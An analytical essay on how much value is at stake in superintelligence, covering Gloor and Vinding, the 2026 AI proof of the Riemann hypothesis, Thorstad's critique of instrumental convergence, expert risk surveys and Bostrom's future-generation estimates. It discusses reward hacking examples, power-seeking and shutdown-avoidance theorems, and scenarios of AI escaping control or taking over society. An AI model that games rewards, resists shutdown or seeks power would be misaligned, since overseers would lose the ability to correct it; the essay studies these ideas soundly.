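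Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

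All of them take seriously the possibility that people will hand society over to AI, and for the scaling claim this matters more than who is right. A warning against a handover makes sense only if people might otherwise go through with it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, and that only some of those who expect it think it would be good. If people do give systems authority because they perform well, cognitive power will lead to impact without any scheming or conquest. This would also answer Patel's point about physicists, who don't run the world because nobody has offered them that authority.

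The argument from self-driving cars works best for frequent tasks with countable results. People can compare accident rates over millions of journeys, but there is no similar record for running a central bank or deciding whether to go to war, and people disagree about what success would be. So I expect authority to pass to AI one task at a time, starting with the tasks that are easiest to measure. That makes Amodei's distinction harder to maintain than it looks. A city could let AI systems run its traffic lights, then assess its benefit claims, then draft its budget, without anyone deciding that AI should govern the city. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

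Rivalry could lead countries to give AI systems authority even when those systems lack a good track record. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. People can also refuse to give AI systems authority. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." A very capable system could therefore have very different effects in two countries with different laws, even if its cognitive power is the same in both.

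### Gloor and Vinding

Magnus Vinding, who like Gloor writes about how to reduce suffering, quotes Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph and answers it in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He disagrees with Gloor mainly about the claim that impact grows with cognitive power.

Gloor starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and infers that the most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future. Vinding accepts this if "intelligence" keeps that meaning, but objects that people then use the word for cognitive abilities alone. Gloor adds that an intelligent agent must be rational as well as quick, so someone with a high IQ and no self-control may not qualify. Vinding thinks this doesn't go nearly far enough, because it still describes only what happens inside one head or one computer. Most of what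 people can do depends on technology and culture outside their heads.

To illustrate this, he imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and no more energy would be available. People might improve their machines more quickly, but Vinding says that most machines and power plants already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Their efficiency could therefore double only once or twice. People could build more power plants instead, but only with the machines and energy they already had.

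Gloor next argues that there is a lot of room above the human level. He imagines a scale with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750, and no upper end. Natural selection never optimized for intelligence as such, and engineers who optimize for something usually outdo nature. The fastest rockets, for example, reach 36,373 miles per hour, about 150 times the speed of a peregrine falcon. A computer can also fill a warehouse, because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull as a brain does.

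Vinding says that machines have beaten humans at cognitive tasks such as arithmetic for decades, and that the result so far has been to make people better at achieving their goals. He therefore sees no sharp division between human abilities and those of our machines. If the best available technology limits everyone, it isn't clear why another agent in control of the same technology would achieve vastly more with it than humans do. He also finds it very hard to imagine such an agent getting control, because so many people have to work together to keep the infrastructure running.

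They also interpreted the game-playing programs of the time differently. Gloor was impressed that DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi in less than 24 hours of practice, starting from only the rules. Vinding replied that the 24 hours came after decades of work on hardware and algorithms, and that AlphaZero's lead was limited. In 100 games of chess against the program Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72.

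By the end of the opening, Gloor has shifted to claiming that altruists should focus on scenarios in which some outgrowth of information technology has replaced biological minds as the main force shaping the future. Vinding finds it very plausible that biological humans won't control most of the future, but he denies that this is a reason to concentrate on a few AI systems whose goals would determine everything. He thinks Gloor's claim hardly differs from saying that people should try to influence the long-term future.

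I think Vinding has the better argument about definitions. Gloor's inference is reliable only for the overall ability to achieve goals, and Gloor would need a further argument to show that better thinking would bring the rest of that ability with it. Vinding's argument from physical limits is less convincing. The efficiency of existing machines is weak evidence about what new kinds of machine could do. Nuclear bombs, for example, did not come from making steam engines more efficient, and a vaccine can save millions of lives with very little energy. Sunlight also brings the Earth thousands of times as much energy as people use, so the present supply limits how fast an economy can grow much more than how large it can eventually get.

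Vinding's evidence from economic growth is harder to dismiss. By many measures computing power grew exponentially for decades, while economic growth stayed fairly stable and even declined modestly. He concludes that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. A defender of Gloor can reasonably reply that those computers were narrow, and that people still had to do everything the computers couldn't. But this means accepting that a very large increase in one kind of cognitive power had only moderate effects while the other kinds stayed scarce. Vinding also didn't consider that the people who run the infrastructure might hand over control of it, as the dispute of November 2026 suggests they could.

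### The shape of the relation

Even if impact rises with cognitive power, most of the value is at stake in superintelligence only if the rise is steep enough. Cognitive power only ranks agents and has no units, so how steeply impact rises depends on what one measures instead, such as speed, number of copies or computing power.

A made-up example shows why the shape of the relationship between cognitive power and impact matters. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary AI systems, each with one unit of cognitive power and an impact of one, and a single superintelligence with 1,000 units of cognitive power.

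| Relation between cognitive power and impact | Impact of the superintelligence | Its share of the total impact of all AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (impact is the square root of cognitive power) | about 32 | 0.3% |
| Proportional | 1,000 | 9% |
| Increasing returns (impact is the square of cognitive power) | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Threshold (impact jumps to 1,000,000 at 500 units and then stays there) | 1,000,000 | 99% |

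With proportional returns, the superintelligence has far more impact than any other single system but still accounts for less than a tenth of the total. "More powerful minds have bigger real-world impacts" is true in every row except the flat parts of the last one, but only two rows support Yudkowsky's conclusion. The figures assume that the ordinary systems' effects add up. They also assume that the superintelligence doesn't decide what the other systems do, since otherwise their impact would count as its own.

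In a contest, impact naturally has a threshold, because the winner gets the whole prize. A small advantage can decide who wins, and a larger one adds nothing. Soares's argument that an agent would stop trading and start taking once its lead was large enough has this form. But a lead doesn't always decide the result. A later version of DeepMind's Go program beat its already superhuman predecessor 100 games to nil, whereas AlphaZero drew most of its games against Stockfish. Go still left a lot of room for better play, much more than chess did at that level. People who disagree about what a superintelligence could do in war or politics partly disagree about whether those contests are more like Go or chess.

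Greater intelligence should bring diminishing returns where results also depend on other things. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) borrows from economics to describe the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists things that could hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some problems, constraints that people impose, and physical laws. For instance, cells take time to divide, and laws require clinical trials. He expects intelligent systems to eventually find ways around most of these limits, through better experiments or new institutions, but not around physical laws.

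Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works many times faster than a human. A tenfold speed-up is a small return on that much intelligence, but it would still end many diseases within a decade. Intelligence can therefore have diminishing returns and still have very large effects. Diminishing returns weaken the claim that *most* of the value lies with superintelligence more than the claim that a lot of it does.

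In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for instance, still has to change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

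This argument is mainly about speed, and Yudkowsky's is meant to hold at any speed. But speed affects the stakes indirectly. If effects arrive slowly because people have to adopt each change, people have more chances to notice that something is going wrong and reverse it, so the outcome depends less on the goals a system had at the start. Human organizations stop limiting the pace wherever AI systems no longer need them, so it matters whether Patel is right that automated firms will outcompete the others.

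### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Years before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the website Arbital used proving it as an example of cognitive power that would not matter. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* calls an agent relevant if it is powerful enough to significantly change the larger dilemma facing intelligent life from Earth. An agent is irrelevant if it is too weak to do this, or if the tasks people authorize it to do wouldn't have that effect. An agent that could invent nanotechnology and shut down other AI projects, in a way its programmers knew to be safe enough, would be relevant. An agent allowed only to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis would not be, unless knowing the answer somehow changed everything.

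The article makes the same judgement about a machine that outputs only verified proofs. Such a machine becomes relevant when somebody can name a theorem that would make a major difference if proven. Arbital calls building the machine and hoping that someone else thinks of such a theorem "a hail Mary step in the plan." So even writers who take the dangers of superintelligence very seriously treat an AI's impact as depending on what it is allowed to do as well as what it can do.

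In 2026 something close to both machines existed. Williams describes the sequence. In May an OpenAI system resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once (*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts). On 20 November Levent Alpöge and an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had been expecting a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July had expected one in the 2040s.

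Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the model could not have succeeded without months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to apply them. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He chose the problem and published the result, so the model needed no authority beyond permission to work on mathematics.

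Other mathematicians didn't have to trust the model either. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Two of the programs that checked the steps come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. All this made it unusually easy for the model's thinking to have an effect. A proof is valid if its steps are, whoever found it, so the community could accept in a day a result it would never have accepted just because a machine claimed it. An economic policy or a battle plan can't be checked like that, so someone who acts on one has to trust its author.

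The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a large impact within mathematics. Hundreds of papers and books had explored what follows if the hypothesis is true, and their conclusions no longer depend on that assumption. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest thing human minds do. But part of the benefit won't come until people understand the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, even deny that it is a proof, because they think a proof has to give people insight. That seems wrong to me, since the theorem is now known to be true. But mathematicians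 valued the problem partly for the new ideas they expected a solution to contain, and they don't yet have those ideas in a usable form.

Outside mathematics, the theorem itself has changed very little. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so few practical decisions depended on the proof. Nobody has named a consequence of the theorem, or of the hundreds of results released in October, that changes humanity's overall situation. Arbital's example is still correct so far. A system can outdo every mathematician in history at a famous problem and have only modest effects elsewhere, if mathematics is all that people let it do. Two weeks is a short time to judge by, though, and pure mathematics has sometimes become useful long after its discovery.

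The proof may matter more for what it revealed about AI than for the theorem itself. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can definitely be tested, including "make AI better at making AI". He compares the result to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same production line might be able to make uranium that is. Williams takes this possibility seriously and also describes the opposite one, that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. In that case, there could be a strange period in which AI systems solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

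These two possibilities differ less than they seem to. Even if the ability extends only to tasks with checkable results, those include programming and much of AI research, so a model limited to such tasks could still help build one that can do others. Unlike Arbital's imaginary agent, Claude is allowed to do more than mathematics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's codebase in September. Amodei thinks people should keep supervising this kind of work, because AI that builds its successors too autonomously could improve faster than anyone can control.

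## How much value is at stake

Suppose impact does rise steeply with cognitive power, so that a superintelligence would change the world more than anything else people have built. Value is at stake in a superintelligence only if its impact could turn out either well or badly. For example, the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life in roughly a billion years. That impact is enormous, but no value is at stake in it because it will happen whatever anyone does.

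### The case that it could go either way

Yudkowsky uses Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" to reject the common view that a superintelligence would be clever enough to work out good goals for itself. He argues that knowledge and skill at planning don't provide a framework for moral reasoning, so somebody has to supply one even if the machine is meant to do that reasoning itself.

A clever mind could prefer paperclips, but that doesn't make it likely that people will build such a mind. Car manufacturers, for example, don't make brake pedals that speed the car up, although they could.

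Yudkowsky uses his smiley-face example to argue that the mistake is easy to make with AI. The builders' labelled pictures fit at least two goals equally well, such as making people happy and producing smile-shaped objects. Early tests can't reveal which goal the machine has, because at that stage it can only produce smiles on people's faces. By the time it can make smiles out of molecules, it may be too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that if even nice people don't know how to make a nice AI, it makes little difference whether they or bad people build the first advanced one.

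In 2015 he thought that existing algorithms were too weak to show most of these difficulties. Researchers have since seen small versions of them, and the philosopher David Thorstad describes several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One program earned reward for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when it let go. It stood the red brick on end and let it fall. A third, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

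### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will sometimes acquire goals that nobody intended. He denies that anyone has shown that this leads to catastrophe. He concentrates on an argument by Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
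3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Claims 3 and 4 usually depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so that agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad separates three versions of this idea:

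- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money is as useful to Thorstad as it was to the bank robber Willie Sutton, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Goal Realization can therefore be true of an agent when Goal Pursuit isn't, at least when pursuing the goal would seriously harm others. And most people who pursue money don't want to rule the world, so Goal Pursuit can be true without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Carlsmith's argument requires.

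The usual informal defence is that people will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems will seek this much power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. The accidents with buckets and keys involved simple programs, and he thinks language models understand what people want too well to fail catastrophically in the same way. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he says was far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm.

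There is also a mathematical defence. Most of the theorems about power-seeking build on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, who define an agent's power in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, and R(s) is the reward for the state itself, which they subtract because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. E averages over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of assigning rewards to states. A machine that has switched off can only stay off, so staying on is better for most assignments of rewards.

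Thorstad describes an agent that can enter one of two rooms or switch itself off. It values being off at 3, two positions in the left room at 2 each and two positions in the right room at 1 each, so it switches itself off. But if someone shuffles these values at random among the five outcomes, being off gets the 3 only one time in five. The other four times, the agent's favourite outcome is in a room, so it has a reason to stay on.

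Thorstad objects that such counts are poor evidence of what an agent will do, because it acts on the values it has and not on shuffled ones. When he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most shuffles of his values would favour a crime, and adding more crimes to the list raises that proportion without making him more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now choose to enter the network. Either this is an easy solution to the danger or counting options is a poor guide to behaviour. Finally, "power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

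The objection to the theorem is convincing. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because of Hume's gap. A model can know why giving people tumours would be wrong without that knowledge determining what it does, and its answer in a chat is a poor guide to how it would behave with real power over those people. But Thorstad is right that a system that has learned from a large share of human writing is very different from one that knows only labelled pictures. It would know that its makers didn't want molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky therefore has to argue that the system wouldn't care, and his example of labelled pictures doesn't show that.

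Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that catastrophe is impossible. Catastrophe might also happen without machines seeking power, for instance if a few people used an obedient superintelligence against everyone else. So the outcome could still be good or catastrophic, but catastrophe may be much less probable than Carlsmith's argument suggests. How much this lower probability matters depends on what one means by "the stakes".

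### Three different quantities

People use the phrase for at least three numbers:

- **The gap between outcomes** is the value of the best outcome minus the value of the worst.
- **The weighted gap** is that gap multiplied by the probability that people build superintelligence.
- **The expected loss** is the weighted gap multiplied again, by the probability of disaster if they do build it.

All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 8 billion people, and in the worst outcome they all die. The chance that people build superintelligence is 50%, and the chance of disaster if they do is 5%. For comparison, a present harm is certain to deprive each of 10 million people of 1% of the value of a life.

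| | Superintelligence | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between outcomes | 8 billion lives | 100,000 lives |
| Weighted gap | 0.5 × 8 billion = 4 billion | 1 × 100,000 = 100,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.5 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 200 million | 1 × 1 × 100,000 = 100,000 |

The three quantities are equal for the present harm because nothing about it is uncertain, which makes it easy to compare the harm with the wrong number for superintelligence. The 100,000 is an expected loss, so it should be compared with the expected loss from superintelligence, which is 200 million, or 2,000 times as much. Comparing it with 4 billion, the loss if disaster happens, would make superintelligence seem to matter 40,000 times as much. The two expected losses would be equal if the chance of disaster were one in 40,000.

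Thorstad's objection affects only the last row. If it persuades someone to lower the chance of disaster from 5% to 0.05%, the expected loss falls from 200 million lives to 2 million, but the two gaps stay the same. Yudkowsky's claim that most of the *value at stake* lies with superintelligence is about a gap, so he can accept a low but nonzero probability of disaster. The expected loss is the relevant figure for deciding how worried to be.

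The expected loss can also mislead. If disaster were certain to follow, the expected loss would reach its maximum of 4 billion lives, but the gap would be zero because no other outcome would be possible. None of the three numbers measures how much anyone's work would change the outcome.

The 50% figure is hypothetical but plausible. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, gave a median probability of 80% to AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superintelligence would be more capable than that, so its probability may well be lower.

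### Counting the benefits

In the example, the best outcome is that everyone goes on living as they do now. A good superintelligence might do far better, by curing diseases or ending poverty. If it doubled the value of everyone's life, the gap would be 16 billion present-day lives instead of 8 billion, and the weighted gap would be 8 billion. Someone who thinks only about the dangers or only about the benefits therefore underestimates the value at stake.

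AI researchers tend to expect AI's benefits to exceed its risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal and 9% said the risks are greater. They answered in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length were released, and the question was about AI in general. A researcher can also consistently believe that AI will probably do much more good than harm and that there is a 5% chance it will kill everyone.

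### How likely experts think a disaster is

The best-known survey asked AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some researchers gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. The question had no deadline and didn't ask people to assume that superintelligence arrives, so a 5% answer is more pessimistic than the 5% in the invented example, where the overall chance of disaster is 2.5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey framed the question.

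A newer panel answered questions with clearer thresholds. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, researchers for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They asked this for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

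| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people. A 10% chance of at least that many deaths by 2100 means an expected loss of at least 80 million lives if AI progress is rapid, and a 2% chance means at least 16 million if it is slow. The rapid scenario is closer to superintelligence, so these answers support Yudkowsky's view that more capable AI brings more risk. But they also imply that a large risk remains without superintelligence. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

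Other figures sound more alarming because their threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030. But the category just below "catastrophic" ended at a million deaths or $10 billion in financial losses, so a catastrophic outcome could be hundreds of times smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity. Using those percentages in a calculation about extinction would be a mistake.

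Individual researchers disagree widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50%, with no stated timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% for an existential catastrophe and Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

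Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree, and found two clusters of opinion. Some experts regard AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others see future AI as an agent that may escape control and will develop a drive to preserve itself. The less worried cluster was also less familiar with AI safety theory, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field takes this to mean that advocates should explain the basic concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one safety fellowship. Being familiar with instrumental convergence also differs from having a good argument for it, as Thorstad's paper makes clear. Still, 77% of respondents agreed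 that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate them.

Estimates of the risk vary greatly depending on who is asked. People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% when asked a slightly different version of the 2023 question beforehand. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 AI models gave to the 2023 question. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the models had probably learned from the same published polls.

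All these numbers are opinions. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions correctly, so we can't use past performance to choose between Hubinger and LeCun. With the invented weighted gap of 4 billion lives, a 50% chance of disaster gives an expected loss of 2 billion, and a 0.1% chance gives 4 million. Both are much larger than the invented present harm. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the chance is effectively zero will find no expected loss.

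### Adding future generations

So far the example has counted only people now alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war. If only present people count, they are right, because the first war kills 7.92 billion of today's 8 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would stop everyone who might have lived later from existing.

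In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many such people there could be. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds at once, or about 10³⁸ human lives per century. For readers who doubt that a simulation would be a person, Bostrom also gave an estimate for biological humans. He assumed 10 billion around each star, which gives 10²³ people. On that assumption, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster.

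Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though delay loses value. Galaxies last for billions of years, and starting ten million years late would lose about 1% of a future that lasted a billion years. A one-point rise in the risk of extinction would lose 1% of the whole future in expectation. He therefore estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, though the entry *Astronomical waste* on a forum for effective altruists reserves the term for the loss from delay.

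*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives a more modest estimate, which assumes that no one leaves the Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives in expectation, or 100 million. The paper's larger estimates are 10³⁴ years of biological human life in the accessible universe and 10⁵⁴ years of life for minds that run on computers. Bostrom wrote that even if the last figure had only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures give 10³⁰ lives (10⁵⁴ years is 10⁵² lives, and 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰), which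 is ten billion times more, but the error doesn't change his conclusion.

Using the modest estimate of 10¹⁶ lives in the invented example raises the expected loss from superintelligence from 200 million lives to 250 trillion. That loss would equal the present harm if the chance of disaster were one in 50 billion, rather than one in 40,000. Thorstad's objection could well matter to someone who counts only people now alive, but to persuade someone who accepts Bostrom's figures, he would have to show that the probability is almost zero. Whether probabilities that small should guide decisions is a separate question.

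Bostrom's estimates depend on assumptions about value as well as physics. He assumes that a typical life is worth living, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He also defines humanity as intelligent life from Earth, whatever its species. If machines replaced humans and had excellent lives, little of the astronomical value he describes need be lost. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants a future of strange and varied minds, and he doesn't think machines should serve humans forever. For both, human extinction would be worst if nothing of value followed it, as in the universe of paperclips.

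Bostrom uses these sums to derive a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Besides extinction, these catastrophes include futures in which humanity survives but never develops advanced technology, and futures in which it develops the technology but uses it in an irreparably bad way. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people should concentrate solely on existential risk only if all the likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. Otherwise, a great deal may depend on how good a surviving civilization turns out to be.

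Suppose that in the invented example the chance of disaster stays at 5%, but in the other 95% of cases with superintelligence people get only half the value that the best outcome would have given them. The expected shortfall is then 0.5 × (0.05 × 8 billion + 0.95 × 4 billion), or 2.1 billion lives' worth of value. Less than a tenth of this comes from disaster and the rest from futures without one, so the stakes in superintelligence are larger than the disaster figure suggests.

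### If only some lives count

Many people don't accept that preventing a future person from existing is as bad as killing someone. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist whatever we do. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the 10¹⁶ people who never lived would have lost nothing. Bostrom adds that almost any action with large effects on the future changes who will be born, because it changes who meets whom and when. We could therefore make hardly any particular future people better or worse off.

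He calculated that if extinction took an average of 40 years from each of the 6 billion people alive in 2003, it would be a huge disaster, but of roughly the same size as poverty, hunger and disease. For someone with a person-affecting view, preventing it would be very important but "not completely dominating". The figures in the invented example agree with this. Even without future people, superintelligence has a much larger expected loss than the present harm. But about 60 million people die each year from all causes, so an expected loss of 200 million lives equals a little over three years of ordinary deaths. These figures support the claim that superintelligence matters more than a particular moderate harm, but not the claim that it matters more than everything else.

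Person-affecting views also make speed more important. Suppose a good superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it was switched on. Each year of delay would then mean about 60 million deaths, while each percentage point of risk would mean 80 million expected deaths. Reducing the risk by one point would therefore justify a delay of about 16 months. When Bostrom counted all future generations, the same reduction justified a delay of 10 million years. No machine could prevent every death, so a delay longer than 16 months would be justified in practice, but the gap is so large that two people could agree on every fact about AI and still want very different policies. Bostrom also raises the possibility that some people now alive could survive long enough to share in an astronomically good future, perhaps for billions of years of experience. If there is even a 1% chance of this,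 present people alone might have an astronomical amount at stake.

Discounting the future has a similar effect. Bostrom says that his conclusion holds with some discounting, but it doesn't hold with much discounting at a constant rate. If a life's value falls by 1% for each year it is further in the future, an endless future with a steady population is worth only about as much as 100 years without discounting.

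Suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, can change how the outcomes rank. Yudkowsky describes his good future as one in which most minds are happy most of the time. In a civilization that spans galaxies, that leaves room for a vast number of unhappy minds. A universe of paperclips contains no suffering once the last victims have died. The strictest suffering-focused view therefore prefers the paperclips, while milder views that also give weight to happiness may keep Yudkowsky's order. All of these views would rank extinction above a future in which a superintelligence creates or tolerates suffering on an enormous scale.

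Gloor argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that AI should be a priority for people with these views too, because nobody can confidently rule out such a future. The value at stake in superintelligence is then still very large, but for a different reason. A plan that makes extinction less likely could make the worst outcome more likely, if it keeps a civilization alive without improving how it treats the minds it creates. Bostrom thinks it is a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living, since any civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide decent conditions. A suffering-focused reader can accept that and still doubt that the civilization would provide them, and the computers that could support 10⁵⁴ years of worthwhile life could also support as many years of misery.

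## From the size of the stakes to what is worth working on

Willie Sutton's rule leaves out whether the robber can get the money. A shop till with $500 in it is worth more to him than a vault with $10 million if he can open only the till. Premise 4, that people should rank questions by the expected value at stake in them, similarly leaves out whether work on a question can change the outcome. If astronomers found a wandering star with a 5% chance of destroying the Earth next year, an enormous amount would be at stake, but there would be no point in hiring people to work on it because nobody can move a star.

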